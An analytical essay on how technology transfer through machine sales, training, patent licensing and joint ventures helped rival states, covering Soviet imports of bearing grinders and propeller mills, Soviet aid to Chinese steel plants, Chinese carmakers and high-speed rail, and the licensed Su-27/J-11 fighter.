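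The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont made machines that ground the tiny precision ball bearings used in gyroscopes. A gyroscope keeps a missile's guidance system pointing in a known direction, and friction in the bearings makes the gyroscope drift. The US government licensed the export of Bryant's Centalign-B grinders in 1972, and the Soviet Union eventually imported 164 of them.

Critics blamed the 1972 sale of the grinders for a large change in the nuclear balance. According to an account that the blog WeaponsMan quotes, Washington had refused to sell such machines in the early 1960s, and the 1972 sale then enabled the Soviets to aim their missiles more accurately and fit them with MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that each have their own target. OTA also used the grinders as its example of a civilian machine that might provide a new military capability, but called this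 an allegation.

Soviet industry had been working on such bearings long before the Bryant sale. OK-Loza, a Russian bearing maker, traces its origins to a decree that Stalin signed on 18 May 1949, 23 years before the sale, ordering precision bearings for rocket gyroscopes. Soviet designers began work on the R-36M, one of their first missiles with MIRVs, in 1969 and were testing MIRVs in flight by 1973, so machines licensed in 1972 can have had little influence on its design.

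Part of the supposed effect of Western technology on Soviet missiles never happened. American intelligence estimated the accuracy of the modernised Soviet missiles of the late 1970s at 220 to 280 metres, but Russian test results later showed that they were significantly less accurate.

The grinders probably still helped Soviet factories make good bearings in greater numbers and with fewer rejects, which matters to a country building hundreds of missiles. The Soviet Union would not have tried for a decade to buy them if it already had all the miniature bearings it wanted. But very little evidence supports the claim that it could not have had MIRVs without them.

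### Propellers and quiet submarines

The third sale was illegal. Around 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB, sought machines to cut large ship propellers. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, which approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls and software. More precisely cut propellers make submarines harder to hear, because rough or uneven blades create bubbles that collapse noisily.

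CoCom barred the sale of machine tools that could move in three or more independent directions, or axes. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two. The biggest had nine, stood two storeys high, weighed about 220 tonnes each and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Kongsberg, which supplied the controls, told its own government that they were for the simpler two-axis model. Kongsberg's specialists installed the controls at the Baltic factory in Leningrad and signed a five-year service agreement, so the buyer received know-how as well as hardware.

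Writers keep repeating four figures about the case, most recently in a 2026 essay from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. Comparing these figures with the King's College account shows where some of them came from.

| Repeated figure | Where it seems to come from |
|---|---|
| Nine machines | King's College lists four nine-axis and four five-axis machines. "Nine" is probably the number of axes |
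| $17 million | The price of the four nine-axis machines. The other four cost $10.7 million more |
| Twenty times quieter | An allegation with no unit of measurement. It may restate the claim that detection range fell from 100 miles to five |
| $30 billion to repair the damage | Takshashila credits the US Defense Department. King's College gives allegations from $1 billion to $100 billion |

"Twenty times quieter" could mean a cut of about 13 decibels if it refers to sound power, or about 26 if it refers to sound pressure. The sources King's College lists include a CIA report, two law-journal articles and newspaper stories. The CIA report dates from September 1985, before the sale became public, and the Pentagon was the source for the press stories. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, for instance, reported in 1987 that the Pentagon claimed the machines had helped Soviet submarines to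 elude detection. The Defense Department was then furious with both companies, and some members of Congress wanted to ban Toshiba's products.

Takshashila divides $30 billion by $17 million and concludes that the damage was nearly two thousand times the price. If the price includes all eight machines and the damage falls within the range King's College gives, the ratio could be anywhere from about 36 to about 3,600, which is too uncertain to be useful for deciding policy.

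Two of the large machines were in place by December 1983, and the smaller ones were working by late 1984. The Soviet navy's Victor III submarines had entered service several years earlier, in the late 1970s. The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020) describes them as significantly quieter than earlier boats and reports that some naval circles called them "Walker submarines", after John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold secrets to Moscow for nearly twenty years. USNI News' *John Walker Spy Ring* (2014) recounts that Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, concluded that Walker's spying had brought the Soviet Union significant gains in naval warfare, including access to American sensor data. Weinberger's department therefore attributed Soviet progress under water to at least two causes.

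There may have been other suppliers. In September 1987, Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French propeller equipment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba*. The company had an interest in saying so, but Takshashila also mentions ten similar French machines. A Norwegian inquiry then found that several Western firms had been making illegal sales. The State Department called this a "durable and well-established pattern" in the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

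The machines could still have helped the submarines that came after the Victor III. The first of the very quiet Akula class was launched in July 1984, only about seven months after the first two machines were in place, so they might have made its propeller, though the schedule would have been tight. They could later have given the whole fleet more uniform propellers. But a submarine's pumps, gears and turbines also make noise, and the milling machines could not reduce that. The Toshiba and Kongsberg equipment probably sped up one part of an improvement that was already under way.

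### The Bucy report

The Defense Science Board's 1976 study, usually called the Bucy report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, appeared between the Bryant and Toshiba sales. It ranked training far above product sales as a way of transferring technology, and based its policy recommendations on that ranking. It recommended that officials concentrate on controlling "arrays" of design and manufacturing know-how, meaning everything a country needs to turn a drawing into a working production line. They should also control "keystone" equipment, the few machines that the rest of a process depends on, and products that come with advanced instruction in their use. They could lift controls on most other products, unless the product itself was militarily important.

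The board wanted the government to refuse anything that would be a revolutionary advance for the buyer, but thought it could usually allow advances along the buyer's existing path. Where buyer and seller were on the same path, officials had to assess the buyer's immediate gain. The board said that an ally that let key know-how reach a Communist country should receive no more of it. It did not trust a buyer's promises about civilian use, because a government can inspect a machine but not what an engineer has learned.

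The three sales look rather different under these rules. The bearing grinders and propeller mills were keystone equipment, so the report does not support the defence that they were mere products. Kama brought in a good deal of production technology, but for goods the Soviets could already make.

The Pentagon found the policy hard to carry out. It started work on a list of critical technologies in the summer of 1976, but by January 1979 it had only named 15 broad areas, such as advanced optics and microwave components. Expert groups had made some progress on nine of them. OTA doubted that any list could replace case-by-case decisions, because foreign suppliers might sell a listed item anyway and an unlisted one could matter a great deal to a particular buyer. Nobody had defined how large a contribution to Soviet strength counted as "significant", and OTA doubted that anyone ever would.

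### Did the Soviet Union depend on Western technology?

Antony Sutton, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought all this understated the problem. In three volumes published between 1968 and 1973, he traced Soviet factories and products to Western originals, industry by industry. In 1972 he told a Republican Party hearing that perhaps 90 to 95 per cent of Soviet technology had come, directly or indirectly, from the United States and its allies. His later book *The Best Enemy Money Can Buy* applied the argument to weapons, with sections on the Wright Cyclone and ball bearings.

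Sutton's archival work on the 1920s and 1930s remains useful, but he is less reliable on the Fiat plant. In a passage reposted by the blog Exploring Real History (2019), he claims that three-quarters of the plant's equipment came from the United States, and calls it extraordinary that this happened during the Vietnam War. He also puts the plant in Volgograd, when it is in Togliatti, hundreds of miles up the river. OTA puts Western equipment at $550 million and Soviet investment, including construction, at at least another $1 billion. Even if Sutton's share is right, American equipment made up little more than a quarter of the total cost.

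Most specialists whom OTA consulted estimated that Western equipment made up 4 to 6 per cent of capital equipment across the Soviet economy. Some Soviet achievements owed little to imports. The country's first stored-program electronic computer began working in 1951, less than a year after its American counterpart, and its engineers had little from the West to work with except technical literature. The gap widened later, and by the late 1960s Soviet engineers were copying IBM's designs.

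Sutton's case was much stronger in chemicals. The CIA estimated that in 1975 Western-supplied plants accounted for 40 per cent of Soviet complex fertiliser, 60 per cent of polyethylene and 75 to 85 per cent of polyester fibre. They also accounted for 72 per cent of the ammonia capacity added between 1971 and 1975.

Even a perfect record of where each technology came from would not show how much time the imports saved. Sutton counted a purchase as dependence whether or not Soviet engineers could soon have developed the technology themselves. Separating the two cases requires an estimate of what the Soviet economy would have done with fewer imports.

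### The econometric dispute

Donald Green and Herbert Levine made the best-known attempt to measure how Western machinery affected Soviet growth. They used a large computer model of the Soviet economy, paid for by the Pentagon's research agency and documented in Green, Guill and colleagues (1977), *The SRI-WEFA Soviet Econometric Model*. They simulated what would have happened if Western machinery exports to the Soviet Union had stayed at their 1968 level. By 1973, the simulated Soviet stock of Western equipment was 20 per cent smaller, and growth over the period was 29.6 per cent instead of 32.1 per cent.

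In the simulation, the increase in imports after 1968 added 2.5 percentage points to Soviet growth, or about 8 per cent of the total, not 2.5 per cent as OTA summarised it. That is a lot for such a small part of the capital stock, but without it the Soviet economy would have reached its actual 1973 output only four to five months later. The estimate excludes the effect of the earlier level of imports, which the simulation left in place.

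Martin Weitzman, then at MIT, took the same data and found nothing. Weitzman (1979), in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, started from a standard production function, an equation that relates output to capital and labour:

Y = A·e^(λt)·(Kd + w·Ki)^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, L is labour, Kd is Soviet capital of non-Western origin and Ki is capital imported from the West. A sets the scale, λ is the rate of technical progress over time t, and α is the weight of capital in production. The key term, w, is the number of roubles' worth of ordinary Soviet capital that does the work of one rouble's worth of Western capital, so w is 1 if Western machines are no better.

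Weitzman estimated several versions of the equation on annual data for 1960 to 1975. The table gives his results for a version in which the ease of substituting capital for labour can vary. The import shares come from his data.

| Sector | Western share of capital, 1975 | Best estimate of w | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industry | 1.9% | −5.7 | −28 to 24 |
| Chemicals | 4.4% | 4.9 | −1 to 27 |
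| Petroleum | 6.8% | 40 | −3 to 1,000 (the highest value he tried) |
| Machine building | 3.4% | 1.0 | −10 to 26 |

Taken literally, the first row is consistent with Western machines having been 24 times as productive as Soviet ones, or with their having greatly reduced output. Across all of Weitzman's main versions, only one estimate, for chemicals, differed significantly from 1, and that version also implied that adding capital reduced output. He concluded that the data contained no evidence that Western machinery was more or less productive than Soviet machinery.

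Weitzman's method could hardly have detected an effect from the imports, so his result does not prove that they did not matter. The Western share of industrial capital stayed between 1.7 and 2.0 per cent from 1960 to 1975. If Western machines had been ten times as productive as Soviet ones, total capital, counted in Soviet equivalents, would have grown by 297 per cent over that period instead of 292 per cent. No regression on fifteen years of Soviet statistics could reliably detect that difference. Weitzman's paper is therefore a strong objection to Green and Levine's confidence, but it is only weak evidence against the idea that some imports were valuable.

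The equation also assumes that a Western machine adds only its own output, but a good machine may raise the productivity of the Soviet equipment and workers around it, as when a reliable pump keeps a whole refinery running. Later estimates that allowed for this did show an effect, both in Soviet industry as a whole and in several of its branches.

Philip Hanson of Birmingham University, who with M. R. Hill had also found no statistical support for a general productivity gap, studied a single industry, fertiliser. He estimated how much extra fertiliser the Western plants had produced and how much extra food it had grown. Plants installed between 1960 and 1975 at a cost of about 2 billion roubles added roughly 4 billion roubles to farm output between 1970 and 1975 alone. That figure is an upper limit, because plants of Soviet or East European design would have produced some of the gain anyway.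 It is still much clearer evidence of a benefit than anything in the national data.

Imported technology could bring a high return without closing the gap with the West. Around 1960 the Soviet chemical industry was about ten years behind in many areas. It bought technology that was already three or four years old, then took another six or seven years to import and absorb it. By the time a new plant worked properly, its process was about ten years old, and the gap was as wide as before. In the 1970s Western engineering firms were short of customers at home and sold the Soviets their latest designs, so some new Soviet plants were as advanced as any then opening in the West. But the Soviet chemical industry still lagged considerably in introducing new products.

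## Does a rival gain more from machines or from training?

Weitzman found no effect of Western machines on Soviet growth, but he had only statistics for whole industries. Most deals also combine machines with training, so it is hard to tell which helped the buyer. The best evidence that separates the two comes from a Soviet programme, begun in the 1950s, to equip several hundred Chinese steel plants. When the programme stopped abruptly in 1960, some plants had received machines and training, some only machines, and some neither. Machines alone gave a plant an advantage that faded within about 20 years, while plants whose staff had also received training were still pulling ahead after 40.

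### The 156 Projects

China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950. Over the next seven years, they agreed to build industrial complexes in China, mostly copies of Soviet ones. These are known as the "156 Projects", although the two governments approved only 139. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) value them at $80 billion in 2020 prices, or about 45 per cent of China's GDP in 1949. China had to pay for all of it. The Soviet Union charged world prices for the machinery and lent China the equivalent of $2.9 billion, a tenth of what China had asked for.

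Steel took 45 per cent of the investment. The plan was for 304 steel plants in 20 clusters, copying 14 Soviet originals. Each plant was to receive modern machines, blueprints and Soviet experts, who would stay for three years on average. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and factory organisation. Supervisors learned planning and quality control, and technicians learned to run the new machines. Soviet steelmaking was then among the best in the world, and China got some blast furnaces before Soviet factories did.

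Almost all the Soviet machines and training arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment bound for China. The experts had to learn to use the new furnaces before they could teach anyone, and their interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The plants therefore started work with old Chinese equipment. In July 1960, as the alliance broke down, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries. By then 98 of the steel plants had received machines and training, 91 only machines, and 115 neither. The experts took their documents home, and a Western embargo left China with almost no other foreign source of machines or training until at least 1978.

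The steel plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan show how much depended on luck. Each was supposed to get a copy of the Red October plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. A training team reached China in 1958 and worked at Baotou, but Moscow recalled it before it could go on to Tangshan. Gardner Clark, a Cornell specialist on the steel industry, saw all three plants in the early 1960s. Baotou was making high-quality steel. At Tangshan, workers copied Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapped an enormous amount of what they made. Taiyuan was still using equipment that reminded Clark of the 1930s.

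### What the machines and the training added

Giorcelli and Li collected annual reports on all 304 plants from 1949 to 2000 and estimated an equation of this form:

log(output) = plant effect + year effect + β(τ) × machines + γ(τ) × training + error

τ is the number of years since the transfer arrived, or should have arrived. "Machines" is 1 for every plant that received Soviet machines, and "training" is 1 for those that also received instruction. So β(τ) is the lead of a machines-only plant over one that received nothing, and γ(τ) is the further lead of a trained plant over a machines-only one. Both can change from year to year.

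In plants that received machines but no training, the machines made no significant difference for the first two years, probably because nobody had taught the workers to use them. By the seventh year these plants were producing 12 per cent more steel than plants that received neither. The lead then shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant after 20 years, which is roughly how long Giorcelli and Li estimate the machinery lasted.

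Plants that received training as well as machines produced 7.9 per cent more steel than machines-only plants after two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 and 48.7 per cent more after 40. The two groups used similar amounts of labour, coke and iron, so most of the extra steel came from higher productivity. Machines and training each added about a tenth to a plant's output in roughly the first seven years, and training clearly mattered more only after that.

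Most of the benefit therefore came after the two countries had become rivals. In 1960 the transfers were only a few years old, and the trained plants were probably about a tenth ahead. The gap was still growing in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border. The Soviet Union could recall its experts and their papers, but not what Chinese engineers had learned. The Bucy report later warned of this danger.

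The study cannot show what training alone would have achieved, because no plant received it without the machines. An engineer trained to run a modern blast furnace may be of little use in a plant that lacks one.

### Why the trained plants kept improving

Some of the improvement came from simple routines. Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time to check the chemistry of molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while still making it. Plants with trained staff also did more planned maintenance and lost fewer hours to breakdowns. Five years after the transfer, they scrapped about 7 per cent less steel than plants that had received only machines, and after 20 years about 16 per cent less.

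The trained plants also learned to replace the Soviet technology, which mattered more in the long run. In the 1960s the basic oxygen process, in which steelmakers blow oxygen through molten pig iron, became the dominant method. Continuous casting, which turns molten metal directly into semi-finished shapes, then made the Soviet equipment obsolete. Twenty years after the transfer, trained plants were 65 percentage points more likely than machines-only plants to use the oxygen process and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. The machines-only plants were no more likely to use either method than plants that had received nothing.

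This happened while China was almost closed to foreign technology. Giorcelli and Li estimate that a plant could have paid for both improvements with about six years of the profits it was allowed to keep. The trained plants also ran their own technical schools, which were especially useful during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education in China stopped.

After 1978, Chinese plants could buy Western equipment. Trained plants bought about 20 per cent more equipment that complemented their existing machines and less that replaced them. Giorcelli and Li report the reduction in replacement equipment as 17.2 per cent, but their regression coefficient converts to 14.7 per cent. Trained plants also exported 34 per cent more steel to the West than plants that had received only machines.

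The benefits spread to suppliers and customers. The programme included 684 related plants that were never due to receive Soviet machines or training. Those linked to plants that received only machines produced 10 per cent more than those linked to plants that received nothing. Links to a trained plant were associated with further gains of 20 per cent in output and 19 per cent in productivity. But Heblich and colleagues, whose work Giorcelli and Li discuss, found that counties with one of the 156 Projects were well ahead of similar counties in the 1980s and had lost the whole advantage by 2010, because they had specialised too narrowly.

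### Was it a fair comparison?

The results are reliable only if the delays hit good and bad plants alike. If officials had steered the trainers towards the most promising plants, those plants would have done better even without the training. Giorcelli and Li found no sign of this. In the year before the transfers were due, the three groups of plants had nearly the same output, productivity and staff, and they had been on the same trend for five years. Their planned equipment was worth about the same and was due at about the same time. Officials would also have found it hard to redirect help, since each machine was meant for a copy of a particular Soviet plant and each interpreter had learned the vocabulary for one project.

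Later favouritism does not seem to explain the gap either. The groups did not differ in government loans, political connections or exposure to the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Leaving out Manchuria, where Japan had built steelworks before 1945, barely changed the results.

The data call for more caution, because managers in a planned economy had reason to exaggerate their output. Giorcelli and Li reply that these were internal reports, that customers could check the tonnage, and that after the split Beijing had no wish to make Soviet aid look good. Their table of starting conditions gives average output as about 600 million tonnes per plant, more than half of what all of China makes today, so the units must be wrong, though this does not affect the percentages. It is more puzzling that output typically varied by only 3 or 4 per cent between plants whose workforces varied by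 20 to 30 per cent. Giorcelli and Li suggest that using the same old equipment evened out the differences, which is only partly convincing.

However, separate government surveys of firms from all the industries in the programme, including coal and machinery, support the main finding. In 1985 trained firms had 41.5 per cent more value added than machines-only firms, and between 1998 and 2013 they had 52 per cent more. Machines-only firms did no better than firms that had received nothing.

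### German patents without German chemists

After the First World War, the United States gave its chemical firms the right to use German inventions but no training in how to use them. German firms had held 70 per cent of the American patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In November 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress confiscated all enemy-owned patents. From 1919 to 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of the confiscated chemical patents to 326 American firms, without needing the former owners' consent.

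Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, sorted almost 129,000 American chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields. They compared the 336 fields in which an American firm had received a licence with the rest. After the war, American inventors took out about 20 per cent more patents in the licensed fields. French inventors, who could not use the licences, showed no such increase, so a general boom in those fields is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is less certain, because the increase fell to 8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant when Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its main field. Even on that count, fields with more licences gained significantly more.

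The licences took a long time to have much effect because the patents were hard to work from. The largest increase was in patents that Americans applied for from about 1928, six to nine years after the Foundation had granted most of the licences. A court case in 1923 showed that Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, had tried to make the gout drug cincophen from a confiscated patent and failed. The German company BASF had left critical details out of its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce it.

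The chemical company Du Pont seems to have learned mainly by making things itself. Each licence it held was associated with nearly four times as many additional Du Pont patents as a licence held by another firm. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between fields, because Du Pont chose its licences and may have picked areas where it was already making progress.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licensing was associated with a 28 per cent increase in invention in Germany, the unwilling supplier. German firms also soon resumed patenting in the United States.

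### Joint ventures in the car industry

People can also learn by working beside a foreign company. From the 1980s, foreign carmakers formed joint ventures with Chinese firms to build cars in China. The early ventures mostly assembled imported kits, and the Chinese partners learned little from them. In 1994 the Chinese government banned the kits, required the ventures to set up research centres and limited the foreign share to 50 per cent, a limit it lifted in 2022.

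Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, tested whether the Chinese partners learned from these ventures. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW makes cars that use little fuel. If the partners were learning, Brilliance's own cars should have unusually good engines for their overall quality, and FAW's should have unusually good fuel economy. Adjusting for overall quality helps separate what a partner learned from how good a carmaker it was in general.

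Customer surveys from 2001 to 2014 covered 19 aspects of car quality. When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on one aspect, its Chinese partner's own models of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on that aspect than other Chinese firms' models did. The resemblance was clearest in ventures more than ten years old. That makes it less likely that carmakers had simply chosen partners with similar strengths, particularly since most of the early Chinese partners had built few or no passenger cars.

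Very little of this learning went through formal licences. Bai and colleagues found 10,626 patent transfers and licences in the Chinese car industry, only 27 of them from a joint venture. They attribute 34 per cent of the effect to workers who changed jobs and 14 per cent to shared parts suppliers. Both figures are rough, since the data on jobs came from LinkedIn profiles and the analysis shows correlation rather than cause.

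The ownership tie to a foreign carmaker accounted for 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the Chinese partners' own cars. This figure covers only what the partners gained over Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner. Those carmakers could also hire workers from joint ventures and buy from the same suppliers, so foreign carmakers as a whole may have contributed much more.

### High-speed trains

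In 2004 China's railway ministry began to buy high-speed trains from abroad on condition that the sellers teach Chinese firms to build them. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development*, foreign companies had to transfer their key technology and any later improvements, and leave their Chinese partners able to manage without them. Alstom, Siemens, Bombardier and Kawasaki all signed contracts. China Briefing's *On the Fast-Track* reports that Siemens built three trains in Germany and 57 in China and trained 1,000 Chinese engineers.

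The training had limits. *International Technology Transfer and Domestic Innovation* (Lin, Qin and Xie, 2016) describes a typical contract, drawing on ministry reports and interviews with engineers. The contract provided blueprints, manufacturing instructions, training and help adapting the train to Chinese conditions, but not the design principles or the data behind them. Engineers who wanted to develop a new version had to work those out by reverse engineering.

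Lin and colleagues then compared Chinese patent applications before and after 2004. They compared technologies that the contracts covered with other technologies, and the 25 cities where the two state train makers had subsidiaries with other cities. Applications rose by 42 per cent more than these comparisons would predict. The figure fell to 20 per cent when they left out the train makers and their certified suppliers, so other firms probably learned something too. When they repeated the test 100 times on randomly chosen technologies, only three runs produced a significant increase.

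The effect of the licences is hard to separate from that of everything else China was doing for its railways. Between 2004 and 2010, patents in these technologies grew more than sixfold in the cities with train makers, but they also grew almost fivefold elsewhere. The government was paying for a huge construction programme and had told universities to help the train makers absorb the foreign designs. In 2008 it launched a research effort to reach 350 kilometres an hour, when the imported technology was meant for 250. Some of the 42 per cent must come from that spending. A patent also doesn't prove that anyone built a better train, although Lin, Qin and Xie (2021) later found that nearby firms had also increased their productivity and revenue.

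The foreign train makers may have lost revenue that would have paid for further research. ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021), from an American think tank critical of Chinese trade policy, argues that they did. The case of the German chemical firms does not disprove this, because the United States took their patents once, in an emergency, whereas China set conditions for access to a market that the train makers wanted to keep.

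### From percentages to years

None of these studies set out to measure time saved, but the car study allows a rough estimate. The Chinese partners' own models had 498 defects on the survey's scale in 2001 and 375 fewer by 2014, an average improvement of 29 a year. Bai and colleagues attribute 31 of the 375 to the ownership tie with a foreign carmaker. At the average pace, an improvement of 31 takes about 13 months, so that is roughly how much time the tie saved compared with a Chinese firm that had no foreign partner.

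For steel, the answer depends on how fast a plant would have grown without help. A plant growing by 5 per cent a year would make up the trained plants' 19 per cent lead in less than four years, while one growing by 2 per cent would need almost nine. But output at the plants that received nothing stayed mostly flat for decades, so their record gives no finite estimate of T(alone).

For the train contracts, there is at least a plausible estimate of T(with transfer), the time China needed to master the technology with foreign help. In 2007, three years after the first contracts, the ministry's former chief engineer announced that China had mastered the core technologies, though he had a strong interest in saying so. Nobody has made a good estimate of T(alone), the time China would have needed without that help. The country had been planning high-speed railways since the early 1990s, and its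 own engineers might have needed a few more years or another decade.

These studies provide even less evidence about military strength. A country needs more steel to build more tanks, but steel tonnage does not show whether a plant can make armour. Lin and colleagues mention that the dynamos in the licensed trains could be adapted for submarines, but they counted patents and did not check whether anyone had done so.

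## Can a licence still help a rival copy modern weapons?

In the mid-1990s Russia agreed to let China build up to 200 Su-27 fighters at Shenyang. Chinese workers learned to make the airframe within about eight years, but in November 2018 some of China's newest fighters were still flying with Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that such delays are now normal, because modern weapons are so complex that copying them saves far less time and money than it did a century ago.

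### Why copying has become harder

Copying a weapon has an advantage over inventing one only if the copier can cheaply acquire the laboratories, factories and skills it needs, and if the inventor's know-how reaches it quickly. Gilli and Gilli think both conditions largely held around 1900 but have become harder to meet as weapons have grown more complex.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any part may interfere with any other, so the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of parts. There are about 45,000 possible pairs among 300 parts and about 45 billion among 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software adds to the work, having grown from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

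Weapons makers also share less with civilian industry than they once did. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a carmaker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting work. Today's military engine makers use machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating make it hard for radar to detect, but three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make it easier to detect. A country with an excellent car industry therefore has few of the skills it needs to build a stealth aircraft.

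Organisations now hold much of the know-how, because no one person can master it. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the F-35 programme could pass on only a fragment of the know-how. Even the original owner can lose such knowledge. The United States repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the people who had made it were gone. Recovering the knowledge took ten years and more than $90 million.

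Gilli and Gilli argue that China cannot catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, but they do not predict that it will fail. The publisher's summary of their article makes a stronger claim, that imitation "no longer saves time or money".

### The Dreadnought and the stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli tested their argument on two rising powers, one of them Germany. The British battleship Dreadnought, commissioned in 1906, made all earlier battleships obsolete because it was faster and had two to three times their firepower. Germany had only slightly more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its navy reacted slowly. The navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun ship since 1903, but German yards kept drawing up outdated designs until late 1905. The navy's chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had also held back research on turbines.

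Germany still had comparable ships within three to five years. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour about as effective as British eight-inch armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets. Germany had some foreign help, since a British company set up a turbine plant in Germany and the German navy bought a British rangefinder to compare with its own. But by 1910–11 German firms without a foreign partner were also building modern turbines.

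China had much more help with its stealth fighter, the J-20. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. China began the J-20 programme in the late 1990s, tested the aircraft in 2010 and put it into service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior to the American F-22 because radar could detect it more easily from the side and rear, its flight software had faults and its engines lacked power. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015.

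By this account, copying brought China little. The J-20 took about twenty years to develop, as the F-22 had. Gilli and Gilli put the cost saving at 14 to 20 per cent, but the prices they quote ($100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22) imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent.

But comparing the two schedules does not show how much time China saved. The F-22's schedule is how long American industry needed, and China started with factories that had built only Soviet fighter designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Without foreign help, China would surely have taken longer than the Americans did. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told a US congressional commission that China would probably have needed years longer to produce a stealth fighter without espionage, but he offered no calculation to support this (Lewis (2014), in *Factors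 influencing the advancement of China's military technology*).

### The missing arms trade

International Security, which published Gilli and Gilli's article, later printed two responses and their reply in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019). Robert Farley, who writes about military technology, pointed out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* that Gilli and Gilli had said little about the legal arms trade, in which sellers increasingly transfer production technology along with the weapons. He suggested that voluntary cooperation between factories may well spread military technology more effectively than the hacking that worries Western analysts.

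Farley also doubted that the two cases were comparable. The Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies. Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. Precision-guided weapons would be a closer modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those better than stealth. Many industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, so the spread of these missiles depends more on governments' decisions than on technical difficulty.

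Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its time and relied on new components. They added that the F-22 also improved on earlier stealth aircraft, engines and sensors. In a second instalment, they noted that a Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and that no other country had yet fielded anything like the F-22 or the B-2 stealth bomber. This is a good answer about stealth, but it does not cover missiles, and they do not discuss the arms trade in either instalment.

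Their own theory partly supports Farley, because a licence with training can give a copier access to a design team's experience and hacking cannot.

### What Russia licensed

The Su-27 is a large, twin-engined late-Soviet fighter. According to Flight International, China had already bought 50 finished aircraft, delivered in 1992 and 1996, when Shenyang was preparing to assemble its own. Aviation Week's *Shenyang J-11/J-15/J-16* describes a 15-year licence, sold in 1995 for more than $2 billion, to build up to 200 aircraft under the Chinese name J-11. Other accounts date the agreement to 1996 and give prices from $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion, perhaps because they count different parts of the deal. The Federation of American Scientists lists $650 million for technical documents and $850 million for parts, instruments and equipment.

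Under the licence, China could build the J-11's airframe but had to import the engines, radar and avionics (the aircraft's electronics) from Russia, according to the encyclopedia article *Shenyang J-11*. The National Interest's *China Stole This Fighter From Russia* reports that Moscow made this a condition of the deal. Russia's Komsomolsk factory would eventually supply about 30 per cent of each aircraft, including the engines and avionics. China also could not export any J-11s without Russian consent.

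Within those limits, Russia taught the Chinese a good deal. Its experts showed workers how to assemble the aircraft from imported materials and trained them to make some of the key materials themselves. The Shenyang factory completed its first two J-11s in December 1998, but they were so poorly made that Russian specialists had to help rebuild them, and it had built only five by 2000. By 2003 the quality was good and the factory was making airframe parts of its own.

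Shenyang assembled only about 100 of the 200 aircraft. Gilli and Gilli write that China suddenly broke the agreement in 2004 to build its own version. According to Lewis, Russia cancelled the licence after China unveiled a prototype that looked exactly like the Su-27 and claimed to have developed it alone. Both accounts may describe the same dispute. ArmsNet's *J-11 (Flanker-L) Chinese Air Superiority Fighter*, a weak source, dates a mock-up of an upgraded J-11 to mid-2002, so Shenyang had probably been planning to replace the Russian parts for some time before the agreement ended. Russia still wanted Chinese business, and in 2013 it agreed to resume sales of advanced weapons.

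In 2007, state television showed the Chinese version, the J-11B, in air force service. According to All-Aero's *Shenyang J-11* (2025), the main changes were Chinese WS-10 engines and onboard systems, composite materials that made it 700 kilograms lighter, and the ability to carry Chinese weapons, including anti-ship missiles.

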